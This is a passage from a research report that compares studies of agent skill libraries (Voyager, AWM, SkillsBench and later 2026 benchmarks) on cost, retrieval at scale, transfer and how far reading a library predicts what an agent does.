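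Many of the failures came from the numbers that identify buttons and boxes. These can change when a page reloads, so a function that clicks a button and then types into box 1381 may fail because box 1381 no longer exists. A plain agent avoids this by reading the page again before each action. Other functions worked but were too specific. One that filled in a refund form always gave the same reason, "It broke after just three days of use".

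AWM's judge made a different kind of mistake by accepting sessions that had failed. On the shop's tasks, about half the routines AWM extracted came from sessions that failed WebArena's own check. On the discussion forum with Gemini 3 Flash, the share was 11%, and this was the one case in which AWM tied with the plain agent, at 47.5%. The plain agent still used fewer tokens, and it moved ahead when Hajimiri and colleagues gave it more steps.

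### Keeping skills or keeping the record

An agent that builds a library also gets feedback and practice. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the value of the library from the value of remembering what happened. Their test covers five domains (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work). Each domain has 100 tasks, arranged so that the easier ones come first and the agent can use earlier lessons in later tasks. After each task, the agent receives a score and comments, and can write or revise a skill. The skills are SKILL.md files, which are not purely code.

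In 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain, agents that worked through the tasks in order and kept a skill library scored higher than agents that started each task afresh. But the agents with a library had also kept their earlier context and feedback, so Guan and colleagues added a version that kept the context and feedback but could not write skills. They ran it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare.

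On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that started afresh averaged 0.469, agents with context and feedback averaged 0.585, and agents that also kept a library averaged 0.582. These averages cover only tasks on which every version produced a valid answer, but the last two are also nearly equal when the other tasks are included (0.569 without a library and 0.568 with one). On average, then, adding a library did not improve scores beyond what context and feedback achieved.

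The library did help on tasks that required one exact answer, scoring higher in five of six comparisons and tying in the sixth. In law, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.975 with a library and 0.900 without. On tasks that a program checked, such as producing a working file, the library scored higher in three comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in one. For open-ended answers, which a model graded against a list of criteria, context alone scored higher in five of six comparisons.

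Some of these differences are tiny. For example, four and five correct answers out of eleven would give the finance scores of 0.364 and 0.455. Still, the pattern makes sense. A skill can prompt the agent to check units or give two years in the order the question asks for, which helps when only one answer counts. On an open-ended task, the same checklist may make the answer too much like the last one.

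Guan and colleagues compared scores but not token use. Carrying the record of dozens of tasks can take a lot of tokens, so a library could still get the same result with fewer tokens if it stayed short. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, wrote 384 skills across the five domains and seldom used them, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often.

### Did calling the skill help?

A developer may also want to know whether a skill helped on the tasks where the agent used it. The obvious method, comparing only those tasks with runs of the same tasks without the library, can give very wrong results, as Zhang shows using a coin.

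Suppose every task is equally hard and the library is useless. Each run succeeds if a fair coin lands heads, with or without the library. Suppose also that the agent retrieves a skill exactly when its coin lands heads. The runs without a library use separate coins. For 100 tasks, the expected results are:

| Tasks | Successes with library | Successes without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 where the agent retrieved a skill | 50 | 25 | +50 points |
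| 50 where it did not | 0 | 25 | −50 points |
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The first row alone would make the library appear to add 50 points. Comparing the same tasks doesn't prevent this error, because the agent retrieves a skill only in runs that are going well, so the selection happens within each task. Using the same coin for both runs would remove the false effect, but real agents have no single coin that researchers could share between runs.

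Something similar could easily happen on a website. An agent might call search_reviews only after it has found the reviews page, and by then it has done the hard part. The bias can instead make the library look less helpful than it is, if an agent turns to it only after making a mistake.

Zhang discusses a case in which two simple comparisons give opposite results. Cho and Park tested 17 models, and some succeeded more often when they retrieved a skill than when they didn't. But on the tasks where those models retrieved one, they did worse than in matching runs with the library switched off. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using the skill. To measure that, researchers would have to pause a run just before the agent loads a skill, copy its state, and continue one copy with the skill and one without, under the same remaining budget. The ASI and AWM papers and the budget study don't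 include such a test.

### How many reuses pay for a skill?

If a skill costs *C* tokens to create and check, and saves *s* tokens each time the agent uses it, it breaks even after

*N* = *C* / *s*

uses. For example, a skill that costs 60,000 tokens and saves 5,000 per use pays for itself after 12 uses. *C* should include failed attempts. If only one attempt in four produces a skill worth storing, each stored skill has to repay four attempts.

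The budget study's figures allow a rough estimate of how many tokens ASI used per attempt to create a skill. With Gemini 3 Flash on the shop's tasks, ASI used about 20,500 tokens per task on judging, writing and testing, or 3.8 million tokens over 187 tasks. It made 58 attempts to create skills, so each attempt used about 66,000 tokens.

The functions contained 2.4 actions on average, so each call replaced 2.4 steps with one, saving 1.4. The plain agent, when allowed 10 steps, used 48,000 tokens per task. Assuming it took six steps on a typical task, each step used about 8,000 tokens, and each use of a skill saved about 11,200. If every attempt to write a skill succeeds, the 66,000 tokens spent on it are recovered after about six uses (66,000 / 11,200).

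This leaves out the tokens spent on keeping the skill in the prompt. ASI lists its skills there, and the model reads the list at every step, whether or not it uses them. If one skill's entry takes 100 tokens and a task takes six steps, the entry adds 600 tokens per task, or about 112,000 over the shop's 187 tasks. That is more than the 66,000 tokens used to create the skill. To break even, the agent would have to use the skill (66,000 + 112,000) / 11,200, or about 16, times, which is roughly one task in twelve. Retrieving only a few relevant skills would reduce the added tokens, and a discount for prompt text the model has already read would reduce their cost.

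ASI didn't break even. Even without counting the tokens used to create skills, it used 62,300 tokens per task on the shop site, 14,300 more than the plain agent with the same number of steps. It also used more on the other three sites, so no amount of reuse at that rate could have made up for the tokens used to create the skills. A higher success rate could still have justified the extra tokens, but with this model ASI solved no more tasks than the plain agent.

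Writing skills looks much more worthwhile for long tasks. ASI changed the two addresses in 4 steps, while AWM took 27. At 8,000 tokens per step, ASI saved 184,000 tokens on this one task, almost as many as three attempts at writing a skill would use.

Self-written libraries also look better when they have many users. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) built its libraries before the test instead of during it. Its agent explored each website for 160 rounds, practising new skills or testing old ones. WebArena has about 160 tasks per site, so if a round costs about as much as a task, exploration would double the cost of a test that size. Over 10,000 tasks, it would add less than 2%. Partly for this reason, Hajimiri and colleagues limited their conclusions to libraries that agents build as they work.

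A library built in advance can also pass skills from an expensive model to a cheap one. Zheng and colleagues gave skills written by GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini and reported a relative gain of 54.3% on WebArena. The size of that gain is uncertain. The abstract gives 54.3% as a maximum, while the results section gives it as the overall improvement. The paper also reports GPT-4o's own gain on WebArena as both 31.8% and 39.8%. If people write the skills, the agent uses no tokens to create them, but writing them takes people time.

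## What decides whether a growing library stays useful?

A growing library stays useful if its skills are good, if they apply to more than one task, and if the agent can find the right one. Adding skills doesn't ensure that they are good or widely applicable, and it makes the right one harder to find. In tests from 2026, skills written by people raised success rates by about 16 percentage points on average. Skills that agents wrote for themselves helped much less and sometimes did harm. Even the good skills became much less useful when agents had to search for them among tens of thousands of others.

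### Skills written by people and by agents

SkillsBench is a set of professional tasks, such as detecting an intrusion in network records, that come with matching skill packages. An agent attempts each task with and without the packages, and a program checks the result. The first version, *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. In the latest version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations, the skills raised it from 33.9% to 50.5%. The two gains are almost equal, but the versions differ in their tasks as well as their models. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current task set with an earlier one of 86 tasks and found only 79 in common, some of them altered.

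All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points and mathematics tasks 9.7, probably because models' training already covers more of the standard procedures in mathematics. The success rate on one intrusion-detection task rose from 0% to 81.5%.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average result was worse with skills. These averages are weak evidence of harm, because the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs out of 54. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more convincing case, an exam-scheduling task for which the skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex harness succeeded in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills. Its solver also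 stopped in one run, but the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed. Li and colleagues found the same fault in other harmful skills, which prescribe one heavy procedure with no guidance on when to avoid it.

The first version of SkillsBench also had agents write their own skills, which lowered success by 1.3 points on average. In the latest version, self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points on three combinations, while human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same three. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some had less time left for the task, and some followed incorrect instructions. But the agents wrote these skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to record.

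Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, tested skills that agents write from an example, using 20 tasks with 100 variants in total. A model sees one variant of a task and writes a skill. A fixed agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses the skill on all the variants of that task. The table shows averages over six models that wrote skills.

| Skill given to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
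| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass | 30.4% |
| Revised after the model's own attempt | 31.1% |
| Revised with hints from a teacher model | 27.5% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing in one pass, reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between no skill and a human-written one. The average combination closes 29%. The gap is wide partly because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent often fails without a skill and can solve with a human-written one. On two utility tasks, sorting files and simulating temperatures, every method did worse on average than no skill, although human-written skills helped a lot.

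The learned skills covered about 40% of the key points that a judging model had listed for each task, compared with 93% for the human-written skills. They were not simply too narrow, since they worked about as well on new variants as on the one the model had seen. Whichever method produced them, at least 98.9% of the learned skills contained only written instructions, whereas a third of the human-written ones included scripts. Agents that write skills in this format therefore produce very little code.

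Repeated revision without outside information didn't fill the gaps. In a longer test on office tasks, success rose after the first self-revision and then fell sharply. When a teacher gave hints, success kept rising over four rounds. It is also hard to judge a skill's quality by reading it. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that neither model size nor how plausible the text seemed reliably predicted whether a skill would help.

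### Old tasks under new conditions

A library might also work only on tasks like those that produced it. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 180 tasks in 30 families. In each family, the agent learns from three tasks with feedback from a checking program, then the harness freezes the library. One of the three test tasks hides the familiar problem in a broader request, one has a tempting shortcut that fails, and one requires several skills together.

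Averaging their results over ten models gives these success rates on the test tasks:

| What the agent kept from the learning tasks | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| Condensed records of its attempts | 37.6% |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 32.1% |
| Its own skills, revised after every attempt | 35.1% |

Each figure rests on about 900 runs, so a difference of two or three points could be partly luck. But eight of the ten models did worse with skills revised after failures than with no skills, one did the same and one did better. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the original learning tasks without skills and 48.9% with its finished library. That gain did not transfer to the test tasks, where its success rate fell from 37.8% without skills to 32.2% with the library.

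Human-written skills didn't help here either. Left unchanged, they lowered success by 2.4 points on average. Lei and colleagues had deliberately left them incomplete so the agents would have something to learn, so this result doesn't contradict SkillsBench. But it suggests that a skill covering only the basic case can hinder agents on harder cases.

Agents did better with records of past attempts than with the skills they wrote from those records. This fits the finding in ContinualSkillBench that, on average, agents did as well with context and feedback alone as with a library. Writing a skill means deciding what to leave out, and the models often left out something they needed later. Lei and colleagues also required the models to add a script, reference document or other file at every revision. The libraries grew, but the results did not reliably improve. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose to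 40.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

### Measuring generality by length

DreamCoder, the program-learning system built by Ellis and colleagues, has an exact way to decide whether a function is general enough to keep. It looks for the library that minimises

total length = length of the library + length of all solutions written with it.

A function that many solutions share shortens them by more than its own length. One that only a single solution needs makes the total longer, because the function takes up space and the solution still has to call it. (Strictly, DreamCoder measures length by probability, so that a program made of commonly used parts counts as shorter.)

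Suppose several Minecraft programs contain the same three lines:

```
hold the pickaxe
explore until stone is in range
mine the stone
```

A helper function for this routine takes five lines, the three above plus one to name the function and one to end it. Each program then needs one line to call it.

| Programs that need the routine | Lines without the helper | Lines with the helper |
|---|---|---|
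| 1 | 3 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

The helper saves lines at the third use but not the second. In general, extracting a routine of *s* lines that appears in *n* programs saves lines when *n*(*s* − 1) > *s* + 2. A ten-line routine meets this condition at the second use, and a two-line routine only at the fifth. But long routines usually fit fewer programs, so the best function to extract is often of medium length.

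*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a tool that searches for that compromise. It looks for the function with the largest product, roughly, of its size and the number of places it fits. In one example, three short arithmetic programs all contain 3 + (something × something), and Stitch turns this into a function with two blanks. It starts from patterns that are mostly blank and fills them in step by step. Filling in a blank can only reduce the number of places where a pattern fits, so Stitch can calculate the most a partial pattern could save and drop it if it has already found a better one. This makes Stitch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, with libraries of similar quality.

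The blanks matter as much as the shared lines, because they let one function serve different cases. Voyager's skills have no blanks, and one of LEGO-Prover's lemmas worked only for the numbers 2 and 3. A function also needs a name that shows what it does. *LILO* (2023) extracts functions by compression and has a language model name and describe each one.

Voyager stores every program that passes its check. A stored program that no later solution calls adds to the total length of the library and solutions without shortening any solution. DreamCoder ended up with about 20 functions after working through 109 list-processing tasks, whereas LEGO-Prover collected more than 20,000 lemmas and almost never reused one.

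Useless functions also make the search for a solution harder. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty grows roughly as

breadth<sup>depth</sup>,

where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of functions that are plausible at each step. With 10 functions and a solution six calls long, there are 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, possibilities. If ten new functions shorten the solution to three calls, only 20<sup>3</sup>, or 8,000, remain. But with 190 new functions, of which most are useless, the number is 200<sup>3</sup>, or eight million, which is worse than having no new functions at all. DreamCoder trains a neural network to rule out most functions at each step, a job that retrieval does in an agent's library.

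*SCAFFOLD* (2026) applies the same length measure to a web agent. Every two rounds, it turns action sequences that several skills share into a new skill and has the old skills call it. It also removes skills that no successful session has used in the last two rounds, unless another skill calls them.

The measure is based only on past solutions and doesn't account for the stakes, so a library pruned by it would lose a skill that prevents one rare but serious mistake. It also suits programs better than prose, because a function can take as arguments the details that a general paragraph of advice tends to lose. When Zhong and colleagues showed a model one example of an office task, the skill it wrote led to 56.7% success. With three examples the figure was 23.3%, and with five it was 27.8%. They think the model dropped useful details to cover every example.

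### How the right skill gets lost

A library of good, general skills is still useless if the agent can't find the right one. Li and colleagues counted about two million skill packages in public collections, with some duplicates between collections. Half of the SKILL.md files they measured were longer than about 1,200 tokens, so a harness can't put thousands of them in a prompt and has to choose which ones to include.

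Near-duplicates crowd out other skills because a harness like Voyager's shows the model a fixed number of matches, such as the top five. If the library has six versions of a program for mining cobblestone, five of them can fill the list and leave out the program for making the pickaxe. Unrelated skills cause trouble when there are many of them. Suppose each one has a 1 in 200 chance of looking more similar to the task than the right skill does. About one will rank above the right skill in a library of 200, but about ten will in a library of 2,000, usually pushing the right skill out of the top five.

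Some harnesses instead list every skill's name and description and let the model choose. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill from such lists. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200. Accuracy fell to half its maximum at roughly 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini.

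These models were old by 2026, and *Skill-Use* (2026), which tested lists of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, found a different curve. Most of the drop came between 1 and 10 skills, especially for weaker models, and the curve was nearly flat after that. When a model failed, it had usually used no skill at all rather than the wrong one.

Both tests measured the choice of skill, whereas *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) measured how well the agent did its work and found that a larger library helped in every domain. The first 200 skills raised scores by between 3.1 points, for the music program Reaper, and 14.2 points, for Excel. Going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8 points. The early skills covered common operations and the later ones covered special cases, so each addition brought something new, at least until the library covered most of what the tasks required. A library that stores every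 success may instead add skills that repeat what it already contains.

Retrieving only some skills keeps the prompt short but can lower success. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) compared loading a whole library with retrieving skills by similarity. On SkillsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25.0% with the whole library and 19.3% with similarity search. A third method, which also follows recorded links from a skill to the skills it depends on, scored 31.0%. These links can lead to a prerequisite that isn't similar to the task, as in the pickaxe example. With 2,000 skills, loading everything took an average of 5.84 million tokens per task, compared with at most 1.4 million for either retrieval method.

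### Searching 34,198 skills

Most tests of skills, including SkillsBench, give the agent skills that people picked for the task, a weakness that *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also points out. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed this help step by step in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
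|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with orders to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The task's own skills | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five found by searching, own skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five found by searching, own skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain from the task's own skills fell from 15.8 points to 4.7 when it had to search a collection for them. Kimi kept about two thirds of its gain and Qwen somewhat more than half. When the collection did not contain the task's own skills, the models gained little or nothing. Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

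Part of the loss comes from the search. The best method, in which the model writes several queries and inspects the results, returned 65.5% of the right skills in the top five results. A single similarity search returned 47.0%, and keyword search returned 26.6%. Voyager's retrieval did much better, but its library was far smaller.

Another part of the loss comes from how the model chooses among skills. In one version of the test, Claude had all the right skills plus enough similar ones to bring the total to five. Its success rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it loaded all the right skills fell from 49% to 31%. The added skills therefore removed about half of Claude's gain. Qwen's score rose slightly in the same test, from 31.6% to 33.7%, so the effect may depend on the model or its harness.

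The results also raise doubts about how far the SkillsBench gains apply elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that its skills fit the tasks too closely. In a task about floods, for example, three skills supply the source of the water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues guard against this with rules that require authors to write skills independently of the tasks and ban task-specific values. Even so, a gain of 16 points is best read as what a closely matching skill can add.

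Even among the top search results, the most relevant skill is not always the most useful. Cheng and colleagues took 23 tasks and tested the five most relevant public skills for each. In 16 of 69 comparisons, the top-ranked skill did worse than a lower-ranked one. For a task on harmonising laboratory measurements, the top result was a unit converter that required the original unit as input, but the task included working out that unit. They then had a model list the operations in each task and rank the skills by how many they supported. The top-ranked skill's results improved by 4.35 points with two combinations of model and harness, and by 5.80 with a third. These gains amount to three or four more successes in 69 runs, so the method looks promising but needs a larger test.

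### Merging, pruning and splitting

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a harness that clears clutter from its library with two simple rules. It deletes a skill after five rounds without use, and it merges a new skill with an old one if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8. The first rule can delete skills needed for rare jobs, and the second can merge skills that do different things. In the earlier example of retrieval, the invented embeddings of the two mining programs have a similarity of about 0.94, so the second rule would merge them, although one mines ordinary stone and the other mines deepslate far underground.

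A safer approach is to test each change. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that runs the changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the change only if the score improves. This shows whether the library as a whole got better, whereas Voyager's check shows only that a program did its job once. However, it requires a round of test runs for every proposed change. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a method that takes skills that help on some tasks but hurt on others and splits them into versions with explicit conditions for use. It keeps a split only if the new library does at least as well on the test tasks.

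*SkillOps* (2026) tested a system that removes damaged skills before the agent searches the library. In a stress test, the library grew from 200 skills to 2,000 while the share of damaged ones rose from 15% to 90%. The number of sound skills rose only from 170 to 200, so nearly all the added skills were damaged. At the largest size, SkillOps succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, more than 31 points ahead of the next system. The other systems increasingly retrieved duplicates and broken skills. SkillOps also rejects combinations of skills that don't fit together, so the test doesn't show how much the clean-up alone contributed. The researchers also added the damage themselves, and it may be easier to detect than the faults that build up in real use.

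An agent can also split a skill when using it, without changing the library. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides skills into four layers, from general policies down to single actions. For each part of a retrieved skill, a model decides whether to accept it, break it down further, rewrite it or skip it. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this raised the success rate from 45.0% to 51.3%.

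Liu and colleagues also had the agent attempt the task once, then write new skills from the useful parts of what it had retrieved. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to the 51.2% it reached with the task's own skills, while Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. The method adds an exploratory attempt per task that the agent without skills didn't get, so the comparison doesn't show that this is the best use of the computation.

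### Do stronger models need skills less?

The 2026 comparisons differ on whether skills help weaker or stronger models more. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills had a larger relative effect on smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. But most of that effect was on how well the models followed instructions, including choices that a skill specifies and a model couldn't guess. Cheng and colleagues measured completed tasks and found the opposite. GPT-5.5 gained more than the weaker Qwen3.5-27B in all three harnesses, by 3.5 to 8.4 points.

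The latest SkillsBench results help explain the disagreement. The gain from skills is the share of tasks a model fails without them, multiplied by the share of those failures that the skills remove on balance. Four models in the same harness, OpenHands, illustrate this:

| Model | Failures without skills | Share of failures removed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 4.9% | 4.1 |
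| GLM 5.1 | 67.3% | 38.1% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.3% | 15.5% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 32.6% | 15.8 |

Weak models have the most to gain from skills but often can't carry out the instructions, while strong models can but have fewer failures left to remove. Across the 15 models in this harness, success without skills is almost uncorrelated with the gain from them (about −0.14). The stronger model gained more in the DeepSeek, MiniMax and GPT families but less in the Claude family.

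Skills can still make up for a weaker model. With skills, MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of the tasks, while its successor, MiniMax M3, solved 29.7% without them. But M3 solved 53.0% with skills, so skills widened the gap between the two models.

Code skills may help strong models more than weak ones. In the NetHack experiments in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, the smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, got 1.7 times as deep into the dungeon with code skills as with primitive commands, while the largest, with 70 billion, got 3.0 times as deep. Across all the models tested, the skills also cut the cost of a game by 86%, because programs take many of the steps without calling the model. Even a model that could play just as well without the skills would still cost less to run with them.

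## Does a readable library show what an agent will do?

A readable library shows some of what an agent will do. Anyone who can read a code skill can work out what will happen once the agent calls it, and a careful reader can find faults that Voyager's self-verification missed. But the code doesn't show when the agent will call the skill, what new code the model will write around it, or what goal the agent is pursuing. Most public skills contain only written instructions, which agents follow much less reliably than a computer follows code.

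### The argument for auditing by reading

Wang and colleagues call Voyager's skills "interpretable", and supporters of skill packages make the same kind of claim for SKILL.md files. Getting from "people can read the library" to "people can tell what the agent will do" takes four premises:

1. The agent's ability is in the stored programs.
2. A person can understand those programs.
3. The agent runs them as written.
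4. Reviewers can keep up as the library grows.

The Minecraft experiments count against the claim that the ability is in the programs. Without its library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts at tasks in a new world, because GPT-4 could write the missing programs again. The control primitives can also do things that no stored skill does. For example, killMob attacks any creature whose name it receives, so an auditor who finds no program for attacking villagers can't conclude that the agent won't attack one. The claim fits *Odyssey*'s small model better, which could hardly write working code without its library.

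### Reviewing five of Voyager's skills

Wang and colleagues published the full code of five skills. The review below is original to this report and is based on reading that code, without running the programs in the game.

| Skill | What the program handles | What a reader can find |
|---|---|---|
| craftWoodenPlanks | Mines a log if the agent has none | Doesn't look in the inventory again, so craftItem receives no item name |
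| mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0 | Explores for up to 60 seconds | Doesn't check for an iron pickaxe, and ignores the result of its search |
| smeltFiveRawIron | Makes a furnace if necessary, and gives up if there is no room for it | Doesn't check for coal or raw iron |
| fillBucketWithWater | Gives up if it finds no water | Doesn't check for a bucket |
| catchFiveFishSafely | Makes a fishing rod if necessary | Searches for water without a limit, and takes no safety precautions |

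The fault in craftWoodenPlanks is easier to see in the code than in the game. If the agent has no logs, the first call mines one but probably ends in the error "No item named undefined". The log stays in the inventory, so the next call works. Someone watching the agent would see one failed attempt followed by a successful one.

Three of the programs don't check for an item they need, although the instructions to GPT-4 require such checks. The search loop in catchFiveFishSafely breaks another rule, the ban on infinite loops. In a desert, only a time limit outside the program would stop it. The program also retries without limit whenever the game cancels an attempt to fish. Despite its name, it doesn't check the agent's health, the time of day or nearby monsters. GPT-4 may have meant "safely" to describe the handling of cancelled attempts, but a reader who relied on the name would expect more.

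The chat messages aren't reliable either. All five programs send a success message without checking the inventory for the result. fillBucketWithWater reports a full bucket right after using the bucket, even if it collected no water. mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0 reports ten blocks "mined below Y=0", but the depth limit applies only to its search, and the mining command accepts any matching block nearby.

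A reader has to know Minecraft as well as JavaScript to find some of the faults. Stone turns into cobblestone when a player mines it, so mineCobblestone correctly searches for stone. Deepslate likewise turns into cobbled deepslate, but the deepslate program searches for blocks that are already cobbled, which are rare in natural terrain, so it may often find nothing. If so, it perhaps passed its check because the agent was already carrying ten of them. catchFiveFishSafely counts every catch as a fish, although fishing also brings up junk.

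A complete review would need more files, because three of the programs call other learned skills (mineWoodLog, craftFurnace and craftFishingRod) whose code Wang and colleagues did not publish with the examples. They list the smelting program as smeltFiveRawIronV2, which suggests that GPT-4 had written an earlier version, but the code has no note of what changed.

All five programs had passed self-verification. The critic checked the state after one run, whereas a reader can ask what would happen to an agent with no logs, no coal or no bucket. The pass is some evidence that the program, the primitives and the game worked together at least once, which nobody can establish by reading. Wang and colleagues chose these five as examples, so they can't be used to estimate a fault rate for the whole library. But they support the claim that a person can understand a short program like these if they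 know the game and have access to the other functions.

### How well people judge learned programs

*TroVE* (2024), which introduced the library system of that name, reports a small experiment that measured this. Six people judged whether programs written to answer 100 questions about Wikipedia tables were correct. Some programs used only basic functions, some used helper functions written for a single question, and some used TroVE's small shared library. The last two columns describe the full set of questions from which the 100 came.

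| Solutions used | Correct judgements | Seconds per solution | Function calls per solution | Functions in library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic functions only | 77% | 25.5 | 24.3 | none |
| A helper for each question | 88% | 30.7 | 8.4 | 537 |
| A small shared library | 87% | 17.5 | 9.2 | 11 |

Solutions with helper functions had about a third as many function calls as those without, and people judged them more accurately. People judged them quickly only when the library was shared, probably because they saw the same few functions repeatedly and didn't have to work out a new one each time. Sesterhenn and colleagues attributed most of TroVE's advantage in solving problems to extra computation, but extra computation doesn't make a finished solution quicker to read.

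The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the model solved only 17% to 21% of the questions in the full set. If the sample was typical, a judge who marked every solution wrong would have been right about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the people who read solutions made of basic functions. People who read solutions made with the shared library were right about eight percentage points more often than such a judge. The time saving is probably the more reliable result, though only six people took part and their speeds varied a good deal.

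The judges also had an easier task than someone auditing a skill library. They had to decide whether one finished program gave the right answer to one question, while an auditor has to work out what a program will do in situations that haven't come up yet.

### What the code leaves out

Understanding every one of Voyager's skills wouldn't explain why the agent does anything, because its goal is in the curriculum prompt, outside the skill library. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to propose tasks for someone who wants to discover many things and become "the best Minecraft player in the world". It also rules out building a shelter, even at night, and instructs GPT-4 to have the agent put on better armour when it has some. These instructions probably affect the agent's safety more than anything in the skill catchFiveFishSafely.

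The choice of task also depends on the information GPT-4 is given at the time. Until the agent has completed 15 tasks, the curriculum prompt leaves out its health and hunger, so GPT-4 can't propose eating in response to hunger. Wang and colleagues also set the curriculum's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.1 for more variety, and used 0 elsewhere. As a result, two runs from the same starting point can begin with different tasks.

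An auditor can read these prompts and settings as easily as the skills. Predicting what GPT-4 will do with them is harder, because that depends on its weights.

The harness also runs every program that GPT-4 writes, up to four per task, without waiting for a person to review it. At most one enters the library. Someone who reads only the library won't see the others, which may have dug up the landscape or killed animals before they failed. An auditor would need a record of every run to learn what the agent has done, and even that record wouldn't include the program it will run next, because GPT-4 hasn't written it yet.

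The premise that the agent runs its programs as written therefore applies only while a stored skill is running, which is a small part of Voyager's behaviour.

### Following written instructions

Most public skills leave even more to the model. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces (sites for sharing skills). Only 12% to 16% of the skills on GitHub and two of the marketplaces contained a script, compared with 44% on the third, ClawHub, which serves users of the OpenClaw agent. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found code files in only 10% of ClawHub's skills a few months later. ClawHub's collection had roughly quadrupled by then, which may explain part of the difference.

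*Skill-Use*, published in August 2026, measured how closely agents follow such skills. It paired 79 real skills with 177 tasks and ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The agent saw the skill's name and description and had to open the file to read the rest. Each run received three scores:

- Trigger: whether the agent opened the skill.
- Compliance: the weighted share of the required steps that it carried out.
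- Boundary: the weighted share of the prohibitions that it respected.

If the agent opened the skill, its combined score was

0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary,

and otherwise it was 0. For example, an agent that opened the skill, carried out 60% of the required steps and respected 80% of the prohibitions would score 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66.

The table shows three of the models. The two middle columns cover only the runs in which the agent opened the skill.

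| Model and harness | Opened the skill | Compliance | Boundary | Combined score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Codex | 88.1% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 0.559 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 32.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 0.267 |
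| GLM-5.1, Codex | 70.6% | 59.9% | 61.6% | 0.421 |

The best combined score was 0.613. Even after opening the skill, no model carried out more than 63.8% of the required steps, so a reader who expected the agent to do everything in the file would have been wrong about more than a third of the steps.

The harness also affected how agents used a skill. GPT-5.5 opened the skill almost every time in both Claude Code and Codex but followed it much less closely in Codex. GLM-5.1 opened it more than twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. The skill and the model were the same in each comparison, so someone who knew both would still have needed to test the harness to predict what the agent would do.

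These scores probably understate how much of an ordinary skill file an agent follows. *Skill-Use* left out requirements that a strong model would meet without the skill, and its tasks included tempting shortcuts that the skill forbids. But the requirements it kept are the ones that change the agent's behaviour, and an auditor would care most about those.

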